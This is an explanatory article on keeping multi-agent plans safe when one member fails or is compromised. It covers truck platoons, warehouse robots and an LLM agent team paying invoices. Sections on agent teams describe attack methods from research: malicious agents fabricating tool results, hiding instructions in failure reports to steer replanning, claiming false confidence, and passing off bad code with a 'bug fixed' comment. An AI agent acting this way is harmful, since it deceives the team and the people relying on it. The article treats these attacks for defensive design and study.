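# Recovering a shared multi-agent plan after one member is faulty or compromised

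## Shared plans and the ways one member can break them

A shared plan divides a set of actions among several members and specifies the order of the actions and how they depend on each other. A member is one vehicle, robot or software agent that carries out part of the plan. Trucks that follow each other closely on a motorway, robots that clear a warehouse and software agents that process a company's bills all work from shared plans. Such a group can do more than its members could do separately, because each member builds on what the others do. This also means that one member can spoil the work of all if it breaks down, sends wrong data or comes under an attacker's control. Recovery means keeping the group safe while this is happening, and then finishing as much of the plan as still makes sense.

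### What a plan contains

Research on automated planning has an exact notation for this. Micalizio, in *Plan Repair Driven by Model-Based Agent Diagnosis*, writes a multi-agent plan as four sets, $\langle A, E, CL, RE \rangle$:

- $A$ holds the actions. Each belongs to one agent, apart from two dummy actions: a start, whose effects are the facts true at the outset, and an end, whose preconditions are the goal.
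- $E$ holds precedence links, $a \prec a'$, meaning that $a$ must come before $a'$.
- $CL$ holds causal links, $a \xrightarrow{q} a'$, meaning that $a$ brings about a fact $q$ that $a'$ needs.
- $RE$ holds the precedence links that settle who goes first at a resource only one agent can use at a time, such as a doorway.

For a precedence link it is enough that $a$ is over. For a causal link, $a$ must also have worked.

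Micalizio's example has two delivery robots in an office. Robot A1 loads a parcel at a storage cabinet, drives to Desk 1 and unloads it there. Robot A2 has to put a different parcel into the same cabinet and later collect A1's parcel from Desk 1. A2 depends on A1 in two ways. It cannot use the cabinet until A1 has driven away (a resource link), and it cannot collect A1's parcel until A1 has unloaded it (a causal link).

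### How one fault spreads

Suppose A1's battery runs low as it sets off with the parcel. In Micalizio's model of the drive, a loaded robot that loses power may still arrive, or it may stay where it is. If it arrives, there is a fault but no failure, and A2's work is unaffected.

If A1 stays put, A2 has two problems. First, the parcel never reaches Desk 1, so the result A2 needs is missing and it has nothing to collect. Second, A2 cannot deliver its own parcel because A1 is still standing at the cabinet, even though that errand is unrelated to A1's. Micalizio compares the spread of failures through missing results to a "domino effect" and points out that even an agent whose results no other agent needs can do harm by locking a resource indefinitely.

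A missing result tends to stop the plan, which people notice, but a wrong result lets the plan continue. In this scheme a robot observes at most the direct effects of its own actions, so A2 has to rely on A1's message. If A1 reports a delivery that did not happen, A2 drives to an empty desk, which reveals the error. An error in data may go unnoticed. A wrong sum of money looks much like a right one, and every later action that uses it adds to what somebody will have to undo.

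### Three examples

The first example is a platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together. Three trucks drive at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second. *A Novel Path Planning Algorithm for Truck Platooning Using V2V Communication* gives three or four trucks as the usual limit, out of concern for nearby traffic, since a line of large trucks easily reaches 100 metres. A driver sits in the lead truck, and the two followers steer, accelerate and brake automatically. Heavy Duty Trucking describes a project in Ohio in which the following truck does this for parts of the trip.

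Under adaptive cruise control (ACC), a truck follows the one ahead using only its own sensors, so it cannot respond to braking until the gap or the speed difference has measurably changed. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds radio messages from the vehicles ahead, which report braking almost as soon as it starts. Engineers usually state the spacing as a time gap, the number of seconds a vehicle needs at its current speed to cover the distance to the one ahead. They also want the platoon to have string stability, meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it passes down the platoon. Without string stability, light braking by the first truck leads to firmer braking by the second and even harder braking by the third.

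In the second example, three warehouse robots have six parcels to deliver, two each. They share a loading bay that holds one robot at a time. Each parcel is a separate job that any robot could do, so this plan is the easiest of the plans to rearrange.

The third is an office team of four LLM agents that handles 40 invoices. An LLM agent is software in which a large language model chooses the actions and calls tools such as a database or a payment service. The reader agent extracts the supplier, account number and amount from each invoice, the scheduler sets payment dates, the payer sends the money, and the reporter writes up the result. The reader agent's data on three invoices are corrupt.

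An orchestrator runs this team by dividing the task among agents, passing data between them and revising the plan. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that works through an ordered list of subtasks. Each subtask specifies one agent, the capabilities it may use, an instruction, and any earlier outputs it needs. The orchestrator sends out a subtask, stores any output, and moves to the next one unless the output, or the lack of one, indicates a failure. In that case, it makes a new plan that replaces the pending subtasks and keeps the finished ones with their stored outputs.

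That last rule is sensible, but it can preserve errors in the invoice records. The reader returns 40 correctly formatted records, so the orchestrator counts its subtask as finished. If the payer later fails for an unrelated reason, the orchestrator makes a new plan that avoids the payer but keeps the three bad records. Mallick and colleagues exclude the correctness of outputs from their basic threat model because open-ended tasks have no known right answer to compare with, though they also test an added check in which a language model inspects each output.

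Truck platoons run on Interstate 70 in Ohio and Indiana, where the states deployed a first pair of trucks in April 2025, according to Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026). Platoons also haul containers at Shanghai's Yangshan Port, according to Pakistan Times' *China Tests AI-Powered Truck Convoys With One Driver Leading Multiple Vehicles*. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which covers LLM agents in general and not only teams, surveyed practitioners with deployed systems in 26 domains and found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

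### Kinds of fault

Engineers classify faults by what the rest of the group must handle. In a crash fault, a member stops acting and sending messages but does nothing misleading. In an omission fault, it leaves out some actions or messages, but the rest are correct. In a wrong-value fault, it produces something on time and in the right form but with the wrong content. In a Byzantine fault, it may do or say anything, including different things to different members. The name comes from a thought experiment in which generals besieging a city must agree by messenger whether to attack, while traitors among them send conflicting messages.

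| Fault | A truck in the platoon | A warehouse robot | The reader agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Its radio goes silent for good | It halts in the loading bay | It returns nothing |
| Omission | Some of its messages never go out | It skips one of its two parcels | It returns 37 invoices out of 40 |
| Wrong value | It reports a speed 2 m/s too high | It reports a parcel at the wrong shelf | It returns three wrong account numbers |
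| Byzantine | It reports braking to one truck and steady speed to another | It reports the bay free to one robot and occupied to another | It sends the scheduler one account number and the reporter another |

A method that handles Byzantine faults also handles milder ones, but it needs more members and messages, and it works only while bad members remain a small enough part of the group. Much therefore depends on which faults the designer expects. Sometimes the group's structure rules out a fault. If an orchestrator stores a single copy of the reader's output and gives that copy to everyone, the last entry in the table cannot occur, though the three account numbers would still be wrong.

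The type of fault describes a member's behaviour, not its cause. A broken member has a defect, while a compromised member is one whose behaviour or data an attacker controls, wholly or in part. *Connected Vehicles*, a survey of the technology, lists both remote hacking of the lead truck and abrupt hardware or software failures among the problems of platoons. Defects and attacks can look the same from outside. An attacker may switch a radio off, and a transmitter with a loose connection may deliver different readings to different receivers without any malice.

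### Why an attacker who adapts is harder to handle

In the corrupt invoice example, a bad scan might randomly change the digits of some account numbers. International bank account numbers carry two check digits, and a randomly altered number passes the check only about once in 97 times, so the bank rejects nearly all the bad payments. But an attacker who controls the reader can enter a valid number for their own account, which passes every time because the check was designed to catch random errors.

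Spare equipment similarly loses its value against an attacker. If two independent sensors each give a wrong reading one time in a thousand, both are wrong together one time in a million. But an attacker who has compromised the unit that processes both signals can falsify both at will, so the errors are no longer independent and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. Past failure rates are also a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can study a defence and change methods.

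An attacker can also target the recovery process. In the threat model of Mallick and colleagues, a malicious agent controls both the content and the timing of what it returns to the orchestrator. It can fabricate tool results, keep the orchestrator replanning endlessly, or fail on purpose and hide instructions in its failure report so that the language model revising the plan adds a subtask chosen by the attacker. A detailed failure report is the most useful information a repair method could have after an honest failure, but a compromised member can use it to manipulate the new plan.

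Some methods for handling breakdowns also work against attacks. In *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons*, Zarrouki, Klös and colleagues (2019) designed responses to sensor and radio failures. They argue that the same responses work against attacks on sensors, actuators and communication channels, as long as some other mechanism has identified the attack. That seems right, since a truck that has stopped relying on a false radio message is as safe as one that has lost the message, but the hard part is identifying the attack so that the truck stops relying on the message.

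### How long each group has

The platoon has only a fraction of a second to react. The survey *Collaborative Autonomous Driving* puts the usual time gap below one second. If the lead truck brakes hard and the next truck begins to brake equally hard half a second later, the gap between them will have shrunk by 11 metres by the time both have stopped. A longer gap would give the trucks more time but undermine a main reason for the platoon, which is to save fuel. CORDIS's *ENabling SafE Multi-Brand pLatooning for Europe*, the summary of a European project that demonstrated seven trucks, reports no fuel saving at 1.5 seconds or more and expects one only below a second.

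A follower also can't switch itself off when something goes wrong, as many machines can. Zarrouki and colleagues stress that a vehicle on a motorway has to keep driving with reduced performance until it reaches a safe state. Help from a control room would come too late for the vehicle's first reaction. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, report that Waabi, a self-driving truck developer, rejects remote real-time control because of the delay and keeps safety-critical decisions on board.

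When a robot halts in the warehouse bay, the others have minutes to respond. If they wait at a distance, the only harm is late deliveries.

In the office, the team has to recover before the first action that can't be undone. The reader's three errors do no damage while they are only entries in a table. If the scheduler has set the payments for next Friday, the team has until then to fix them, but if the payer sends money as soon as a record arrives, the team may have only seconds. The designer can give the team more time by moving the irreversible action later or adding a check before it. Doing either is far harder for a truck travelling at 80 km/h.

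### The steps of recovery

Recovery has eight steps, in the order in which a group with enough time would prepare and take them:

1. Limit in advance what any one member can do to the plan.
2. Notice the fault, often through a residual, the difference between what a member reports or does and what a model or another sensor predicts.
3. Change to a fallback mode, a less capable way of operating that does not need the faulty part, and if necessary go on to a safe state, an operating mode, entered after a failure, without unreasonable risk.
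4. Find the member and the step that caused the failure, which is called attribution.
5. Repair the plan by changing the broken part and keeping the rest, or replan, which means making a new plan for all remaining work from the present state.
6. Undo the damage, by rollback (restoring a saved earlier state, called a checkpoint) or by compensation (a new action that offsets one that cannot be erased, such as a refund for a payment).
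7. Hand control to a person, or readmit the member once it is sound.
8. Test the whole by causing faults on purpose, before the group goes into service and again after every change.

The platoon has to switch to its fallback as soon as it notices a problem, without diagnosing it first. The second truck drops back when a message is missing or doubtful, and the cause, whether a loose antenna or a jammer, can be investigated at the next stop. A false alarm wastes some fuel and road space, while a late one could lead to a collision, so it makes sense to react on weak evidence.

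The warehouse robots can find the cause of a failure before responding to it. In Micalizio's method, each agent monitors its own actions, diagnoses a failure and then repairs its own plan, with no emergency mode in between. The method tries to limit the harm to other agents' plans only when the local repair fails. Knowing the cause helps here because a robot with a weak battery may still manage a short trip, but one with a dead motor will not.

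For the invoices, the first step after an alarm is to hold the payments, which costs little and is easy to reverse, at least for the day or two before suppliers start charging late fees. Attribution comes next, because a new plan that still uses the reader's stored output would pay the same wrong accounts. If one of the three payments has already gone out, however, efforts to recover it should start before anyone repairs the plan, since the money may not stay in that account for long.

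## Building the group so that one wrong member cannot decide the plan

Recovery starts with how the designer builds the group, before anything goes wrong. The standard protection against a bad member is redundancy, where several members do the same job and the group acts on the answer most of them give.

### Voting and the condition it depends on

Suppose a truck has three independent distance sensors, each wrong one time in a thousand. A computer that takes the middle reading can go wrong only when at least two sensors fail at once, which happens about three times in a million. With only two sensors, the computer could detect a disagreement but not determine which sensor was right. In general, a group needs $2f+1$ members to outvote $f$ wrong ones.

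Lamport, Shostak and Pease pointed out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that voting works only if all the sound members start from the same input, a condition this arithmetic leaves out. An input usually comes from a single source. In a platoon of trucks, for example, only the lead truck knows that it is about to brake. If it tells the following trucks different things, their computers may all work perfectly and still reach different decisions. The followers therefore have to agree on what the leader said before they can act together.

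Lamport and his co-authors require all sound followers to act on the same order. If the leader is sound, that order must be the one it sent.

### Why three members are too few

Suppose a lead truck orders two follower trucks, A and B, to either "stay" or "split", and the followers then tell each other what they heard. The messages are unsigned, so a compromised truck can claim to have heard anything.

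In one situation, the leader is sound and orders both followers, A and B, to split, but B is compromised and tells A that it heard "stay". A must still split, because a sound leader gave that order.

In another, the leader is compromised. It tells A to split and B to stay, and B truthfully tells A that it heard "stay". A has received exactly the same messages as before, so it has to act the same way and split. By the same reasoning, B has to obey the "stay" it received, whatever A says. One sound truck splits and the other stays, so the group has failed.

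Neither more rounds of messages nor settling for rough agreement removes this limit. Lamport and colleagues prove that it still applies to generals who only need to attack within ten minutes of each other. They warn readers not to trust informal arguments like the one above, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and refer to an earlier paper for a rigorous proof.

A fourth truck, C, solves the problem. The leader sends its order to each follower, each follower forwards the order it received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three orders it holds.

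- If B is compromised and the leader ordered a split, A holds "split" from the leader, "split" from C and whatever B invents. The majority is "split", and C reaches the same result.
- If the leader is compromised and sends "split", "stay" and "split", the three followers are all sound and pass on the orders faithfully. Each ends up with the same three values and splits.

If a message is missing or no value has a majority, the followers use a default they agreed on in advance.

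To tolerate $f$ bad members, a group needs $n \ge 3f + 1$ members in total. The proof is by contradiction. If some method let $3f$ members tolerate $f$ bad ones, three members could use it by each simulating $f$ members. One bad member would then account for at most $f$ bad simulated members, so the three could tolerate one bad member, which is impossible. The group therefore needs four members to tolerate one fault, seven for two and ten for three. The number of messages grows faster than the number of members, because with more bad members, those receiving an order must also pass on what others relayed to them. Four members need 9 messages to agree on one order, and seven members need 156.

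### What signatures change

B's lie worked because A could not check what the leader had said to B. If the leader signs its orders and nobody can forge the signature, B can only pass on an order that the leader sent. Three trucks are then enough. If the leader sends conflicting orders, the followers exchange them, so each sees both signed orders, and they use the same fixed rule to choose one. The two orders are also evidence against the leader, since only the leader could have signed both. Without signatures, A would know that somebody lied but not who. Lamport and colleagues prove that a signed version of their algorithm works for any number of traitors.

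A signed order can still be false, because an attacker who takes over the lead truck will normally control its signing key too, and can send every follower the same false speed with a valid signature. In the invoice team, the reader could sign its three wrong account numbers and everybody would agree on them. Agreement guarantees only that the sound members use the same input. For an important input, Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate sources and having the members agree on each source's reading before they vote. A platoon often lacks separate sources, since the lead truck is the only source for its own intentions. A follower therefore has to compare the truck's message with its own radar, or have a controller that compensates for false data.

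The algorithms also assume that messages between sound members arrive, that a receiver knows who sent each message, and that it can detect a missing one. A radio jammer breaks the first assumption. Broadcasting can still produce conflicting messages, even though everyone listens to the same transmission. Lamport and colleagues noted the equivalent problem in hardware, where several processors read one wire and a faulty unit can send a marginal signal that some read as 0 and others as 1. A weak radio message that reaches one truck and not the next could divide a platoon in the same way.

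### Filtering numbers with only local information

In a warehouse with fifty robots, each may be in contact with only a few others and know nothing about the rest of the network. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) designed W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), a method that lets members of such groups converge on a number, such as a meeting time or a common speed. The designer first picks $F$, the largest number of bad members to guard against, either in the whole network or among the neighbours of any one sound member.

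In each round a member takes these steps, which *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* also sets out:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own.
2. Among the values strictly larger than its own, it removes the $F$ largest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. Among the values strictly smaller than its own, it removes the $F$ smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
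4. It averages the rest with its own value, using weights if the designer has set any, and sends out the result.

Say a robot expects the loading bay to be free in 11 minutes, and its neighbours report 10, 11, 12 and 95. The plain average of the five values is 27.8. With $F = 1$ and equal weights, the robot removes the highest value above its own, 95, and the lowest value below its own, 10. It averages the remaining values, 11, 11 and 12, and gets 11.33.

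The report of 10 may have been good, but losing it does little harm. The method works without identifying which neighbour is bad. If a bad value is not discarded, it lies between values that sound members hold, so it can't pull the result outside their range. LeBlanc and colleagues formally require that the sound members' values converge and never leave the interval in which they began.

This protection depends on $F$. If a second neighbour also reports 95 in place of the 12, the robot removes only one of the two. It then averages 11, 11 and 95 and gets 39, not much better than the plain average of 44.4. A larger $F$ would have prevented this, but it needs more neighbours and discards more good data. The filter also discards a correct report when only one member makes it and the others report very different values. For example, if only one robot has seen that a fallen shelf will block the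 bay for 95 minutes, its neighbours will ignore its report.

Removing values also weakens the links between parts of the network, sometimes enough to prevent agreement even when no member is bad. For example, suppose four robots in a north hall all propose 10 and four in a south hall all propose 20. Each robot is in contact with everyone in its own hall and exactly one robot in the other. With $F = 1$, every northern robot removes the single larger value it receives, every southern robot removes the single smaller one, and no robot ever changes its proposal.

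This network is well connected by the traditional measure, which is the number of robots that would have to drop out before the rest could lose contact with each other. That number is four here, and LeBlanc and colleagues cite earlier results showing that three is enough for $F = 1$ if members know something about the routes through the network. Members running W-MSR don't have this knowledge, and the network must instead have a property that LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. This network is not 2-robust, because no robot in either hall has two or more neighbours outside its own hall.

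If there are at most $F$ bad members in total and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, W-MSR succeeds exactly when the network is $(F+1, F+1)$-robust. This stricter test requires that either every member of one group, or at least $F+1$ members across the two groups, each have $F+1$ neighbours outside their own group. In the warehouse, a second link from each robot to the other hall would let one outside value through the filter, and the two halls' values would start to converge.

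### How the structure of an agent team matters

Account numbers and program code can't be averaged, so teams of LLM agents need some other way to outweigh a bad member. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the team's structure makes a difference, using six existing multi-agent systems, two for each of three structures. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchical team, some agents discuss the task and another reviews or judges what they produce.

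The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and had to write code, solve arithmetic puzzles, translate sentences and judge which of two texts was better. Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty at a time, without warning the others. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or intercepted its messages and inserted errors.

Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical teams, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, because the paper's conclusion gives larger drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams. Two of the six systems ran only the coding task, so outside coding, the linear and flat results each come from a single system.

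Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer. This redundancy probably matters more than the agent's rank. In the hierarchical teams, the faulty agent was always a debater or solver, never the judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about teams whose judge is compromised. A separate test in two other systems suggests that a fault higher up does more harm. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, the coding score was 26.8 out of 100 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

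The invoice team from the previous section is linear, so the scheduler gets only the reader's version of each account number and has nothing to compare it with.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies: "Challenger", which instructs every agent to question the work it receives, and "Inspector", an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects them. In a three-agent linear coding team, the score was 76.2 without faults and 43.3 with a faulty coder. It rose to 70.7 with Challenger, 74.4 with Inspector and 75.0 with both, which recovers 96.4% of the loss. When the errors came from intercepted messages, using both raised the score from 40.9 to 73.8. However, Inspector can change every message in the team, so an attacker who compromised it would have more power than one who compromised the coder.

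Blatant errors sometimes did less harm than subtle ones because other agents noticed them and asked for corrections. In some cases, the extra check also fixed an older mistake, and the team did better than without the fault. But false assurances easily misled the agents. In one example, all six systems accepted wrong code once it included a comment that the bug had been corrected.

### Can a few sound agents outweigh many bad ones?

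Some results seem to go far beyond the classical limit of $n \ge 3f + 1$, which allows for two bad members in a group of seven. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven LLM agents reached the right answer to school maths problems even when six of them were malicious.

The method weights each answer by the confidence behind it, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. Either the agent states its own confidence, or a small classifier uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether the answer is right. The version with the classifier got all ten problems right in every network layout tested.

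The set-up weakens this result considerably. The "malicious" agents were a weaker model with the same helpful instructions as the strong one and no instruction to deceive. In a first experiment without confidence weights, the seven agents in the fully connected network were right 62.9% of the time before they communicated. Even if the strong agent was always right, the other six must have been right at least 57% of the time, which would be unexpected of agents trying to sabotage the group. Zheng and colleagues also chose the ten problems because the strong model did well on them and the weak one did badly. They trained the classifier on answers labelled right or wrong, and it needs access to the internals of every agent, including any that an attacker controls.

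Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the version with stated confidence against an adversary that sent a weaker model's answers and falsely claimed a confidence of 1.0. With one such adversary among seven agents in a fully connected network, the majority of the honest agents ended up wrong on every problem in AIME 2025, a competition maths set.

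The paper's own method adapts W-MSR to text. Each agent writes an answer and scores its neighbours' answers itself, rather than relying on scores the senders supply. Among the answers it rates below its own, it discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring. It then revises its answer using the rest, and repeats. In the same AIME test, the honest majority was right on 76.7% of the problems. On HMMT-25, another competition set, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries. The honest majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 10% under the confidence-weighted method.

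This is good evidence that receivers should do their own checking, but it doesn't show that the agents needed to talk. On HMMT-25, the four strong agents were right on every problem before any communication, so a majority vote on the seven agents' first answers would have been right every time. The discussion took 91 model calls per problem across the seven agents and made the strong ones slightly worse. Discussion can help more when the weak agents are honest, and it raised their scores in several of Lee and colleagues' other tests.

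In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) have worker agents answer independently and a separate group of evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of extreme scores can't move this point far. This avoids relying on a leader, who could stall the group or push through a mediocre answer. The method assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest, and that the honest evaluators can recognise a good answer.

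Some decisions have no best answer for agents to recognise. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies a task of this kind, in which agents start with random numbers from 0 to 50 and have to settle on any number that an honest agent started with. With no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Just warning the agents that some of them might be malicious cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Actual malicious agents reduced success further, mostly by delaying a decision until time ran out, and rarely by leading the group to a wrong number.

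| Experiment | What the agents decide | The bad members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, stated confidence | Ten selected school maths problems | Six of seven, a weaker model told to be helpful | Nine or ten right, depending on the network |
| Lee and colleagues, testing stated confidence | Competition maths (HMMT-25) | Three of seven, false confidence | Honest majority right on 10% |
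| Lee and colleagues, receivers score answers | Competition maths (HMMT-25) | Three of seven, false confidence | Honest majority right on 93.3% |
| Berdoz and colleagues | A number with no right answer | None | Valid agreement in 41.6% of runs |

One possible explanation for these differences is that maths answers can be checked. The classical bound concerns information that only the sender has, such as a leader's order, where a follower can't work out what the leader told the others. But an agent that can solve a maths problem itself can be right however many of the other six lie. Successes like the one Zheng and colleagues report therefore don't break the bound, because they involve a different kind of problem. The results of their other task fit this explanation. When the agents had to judge whether a request was harmless, which no calculation can settle, stated confidence led to the right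 result on only two to four questions out of ten.

Checkable answers can't be the whole explanation, though. The competition problems in Lee and colleagues' tests also have definite answers, but the confidence-weighted method still collapsed on them because it accepted what the sender reported without checking it. Huang and colleagues likewise found that a faulty agent reduced performance most on code, by 22.6%, even though code is easy to test. But one of their teams did compile its code, and syntax errors barely affected its performance.

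The number game also failed because the agents had no fixed rule for agreeing and tried to do it by conversation. With no bad agents and every proposal visible to all, a rule such as "take the smallest number" would have produced agreement after one exchange. The models were also small, and stronger ones may well do better, since Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. No experiment here changes only whether the answer can be checked while keeping the models and the attack the same, so the size of that effect is a guess. It is safer for a designer to use ordinary code with a fixed rule to reach agreement, and language models for work that needs judgement.

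### When members fail together

Every method in this section relies on a count of bad members, which means little if one cause can make many members bad at once. The three sensors failed together only about three times in a million because their faults were independent. If fog blinds all three once in ten thousand readings, it causes over thirty times as many failures as independent faults do. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same type would hardly help, because fog would blind those too.

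Copies of one language model are an extreme case of members that fail together. In the classifier experiment of Zheng and colleagues, the six weak agents were copies of one model, and all six got every selected problem wrong, so a majority vote among them would not have helped. A hidden instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the others too. In a group of 1,200 copies, the unsigned bound allows for 399 bad members, but one such instruction could compromise far more.

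Using models from different developers should help somewhat, but it can't fix an error in what they all read. If a forger has printed a new account number on an invoice, three different models will read it correctly and agree on it. The office team needs a source that the invoice can't influence, such as a register of suppliers' account numbers that no agent can edit. The payment software could then reject any account that isn't on the register. A compromised reader could still delay a payment or send it to the wrong supplier, but it couldn't send money to an account of the attacker's choosing.

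## Detecting that a member is wrong

The simplest sign of a fault is that a member stops sending messages. Each member sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the others restart a timer whenever one arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, the timeout, they treat the sender as failed. In a platoon, the ordinary data messages can serve as heartbeats.

### Why a slow member looks like a dead one

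A receiver can't tell a dead sender from a slow one, or from a working sender whose messages don't get through, because in each case it receives nothing. A timeout could settle the question only if messages had a guaranteed maximum delay, and neither a radio link nor a language model has one. The designer has to choose a timeout and accept some mistakes. With a timeout of 0.3 seconds, a truck will wrongly treat the leader as failed whenever a passing lorry blocks the radio for half a second. A 2-second timeout makes this rare, but the truck will then travel 44 metres before it detects a real radio failure.

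Such mistakes do little harm in a platoon, where the truck drops back. But in the warehouse, sending a second robot into the loading bay because the first has been silent for ten seconds could cause a collision. The robots can reduce this risk by granting access to the bay for a fixed period, after which a robot that can't renew its permission has to leave. A robot that has broken down in the bay won't leave, so the next one still has to check that the bay is clear before it enters.

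The invoice team risks paying an invoice twice. Suppose the orchestrator waits 30 seconds for the payer and then gives the job to another agent. If the payment service was just slow, the first payment may go through at 31 seconds and the second soon afterwards. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching an identifier to each request so that the service can ignore duplicates. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that an agent writes its request anew each time, so an identifier derived from the original text may not match the retry.

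A heartbeat shows only that the part of the member that sends it is running. A truck's radio can keep transmitting on time after its speed sensor has frozen, so the other members also need to check the data the truck sends.

### Comparing the radio with the radar

To catch a wrong value, a member needs something to compare it with. A following truck has its own radar, which measures the gap to the leader and how fast the gap is changing. Let $\Delta v = v_1 - v_2$ be the leader's speed minus the follower's. The rate at which $\Delta v$ changes is the difference between the two accelerations, so the follower can work out the leader's acceleration from its own:

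$$\hat a_1 = a_2 + \frac{\Delta v(t) - \Delta v(t-h)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is the time between two radar readings. The residual is the acceleration received by radio minus this estimate, $r = a_1^{\text{radio}} - \hat a_1$.

Suppose the leader brakes at 2 m/s² while its radio reports a steady speed. The follower has not reacted yet, so its own acceleration is zero, and after half a second its radar shows that the relative speed has gone from 0 to −1 m/s. This implies that the leader's acceleration is −2 m/s², while the radio reports 0, so the residual is 2 m/s². The disagreement alone doesn't show whether the radar or the radio report is wrong.

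Dividing by a short interval magnifies noise in the calculation. If each relative speed has a typical error of 0.1 m/s, two readings a tenth of a second apart give an acceleration with a typical error of 1.4 m/s², enough to hide light braking. Readings a second apart cut the error to 0.14 m/s², but they give the average over the past second, and a platoon needs more recent information.

An honest message can also briefly disagree with the radar. Trucks may transmit the acceleration they have commanded, which the engine and brakes take time to deliver. *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (Eslami and Pirani, 2025) simulates this lag with a time constant of 0.4 seconds. A truck that commands 2 m/s² of braking is then still 0.7 m/s² short after 0.4 seconds, and a comparison that ignores the lag would treat the shortfall as a fault.

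### Observers, thresholds and persistence

An observer deals with noise and lag by running a model of the vehicle alongside the real one. At each step it predicts the next measurement, subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement to get the residual, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the residual. If it predicts a gap of 15.0 metres and the radar measures 15.4, the residual is 0.4 metres. With a correction factor of 0.2, the new estimate is 15.08 metres. A larger factor would make the estimate follow real changes faster, but it would also make it follow a faulty sensor faster, so the residual would shrink while the fault remained.

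*Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (Doostmohammadian and Rabiee, 2026) extends the idea to traffic in which no vehicle can measure everything. Each connected vehicle measures a few of the human-driven vehicles around it, averages its neighbours' predictions, corrects them with shared measurements, and tests the residual of its own sensor. The method needs at least one fault-free sensor for each human-driven vehicle.

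The next step is to set the threshold above which a residual raises an alarm. Some earlier methods assume that noise never exceeds a known limit and treat anything larger as a fault. Doostmohammadian and Rabiee drop this assumption and derive the threshold from the noise statistics and an accepted false-alarm rate. For normally distributed noise, a threshold of 3.3 standard deviations gives a false alarm on about 0.1% of readings.

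A detector can judge each residual separately or take earlier ones into account. A persistence test raises an alarm only after several large residuals, which filters out isolated errors. Averaging residuals over time can reveal a constant error too small to cross the threshold in any one reading, but it can also dilute a brief error. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), robots spread out over an area while one of them made false movements. On real robots, which had little room to move, tests based on an average or a count of anomalies could miss small false movements, while a test that needed only one anomalous action remained very sensitive to them.

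### What platoon detectors have achieved

An early method comes from Abdollahi Biron and Pisu (2015), in *Distributed Fault Detection and Estimation for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control System*. Each following vehicle runs two observers, one for its position and one for its speed. They are sliding-mode observers, which push the estimate up or down by a large fixed amount depending only on the sign of the error. The average push needed to keep the estimate in line with the sensor then serves as a residual. The pattern of alarms identifies the fault:

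| Fault | Residual 1 | Residual 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sensor | Alarm | Alarm |
| Position sensor | No alarm | Alarm |
| Accelerator or brake | Alarm | No alarm |

Abdollahi Biron and Pisu simulated three vehicles on a 600-second motorway speed profile. They gave the second vehicle a growing position error at 100 seconds, a speed error of 0.5 m/s at 350 seconds and a 1% actuator error at 500 seconds. Each fault set off the expected alarms.

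The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and it tests only one fault at a time. A position fault and an actuator fault together would set off both alarms and look like a speed sensor fault. The method also assumes a perfect radio network and relies on each vehicle to correct its own data before sending it. That works for a broken sensor, but a compromised vehicle could skip the correction.

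Later work deals with false data on the radio link. *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO* (2025) used a traffic simulator to send false data to the eighth vehicle of a platoon. The residual crossed its threshold within 8 seconds. That may be soon enough for a slowly growing disturbance, but a truck following less than a second behind another vehicle would also need faster protection, such as radar-based automatic braking.

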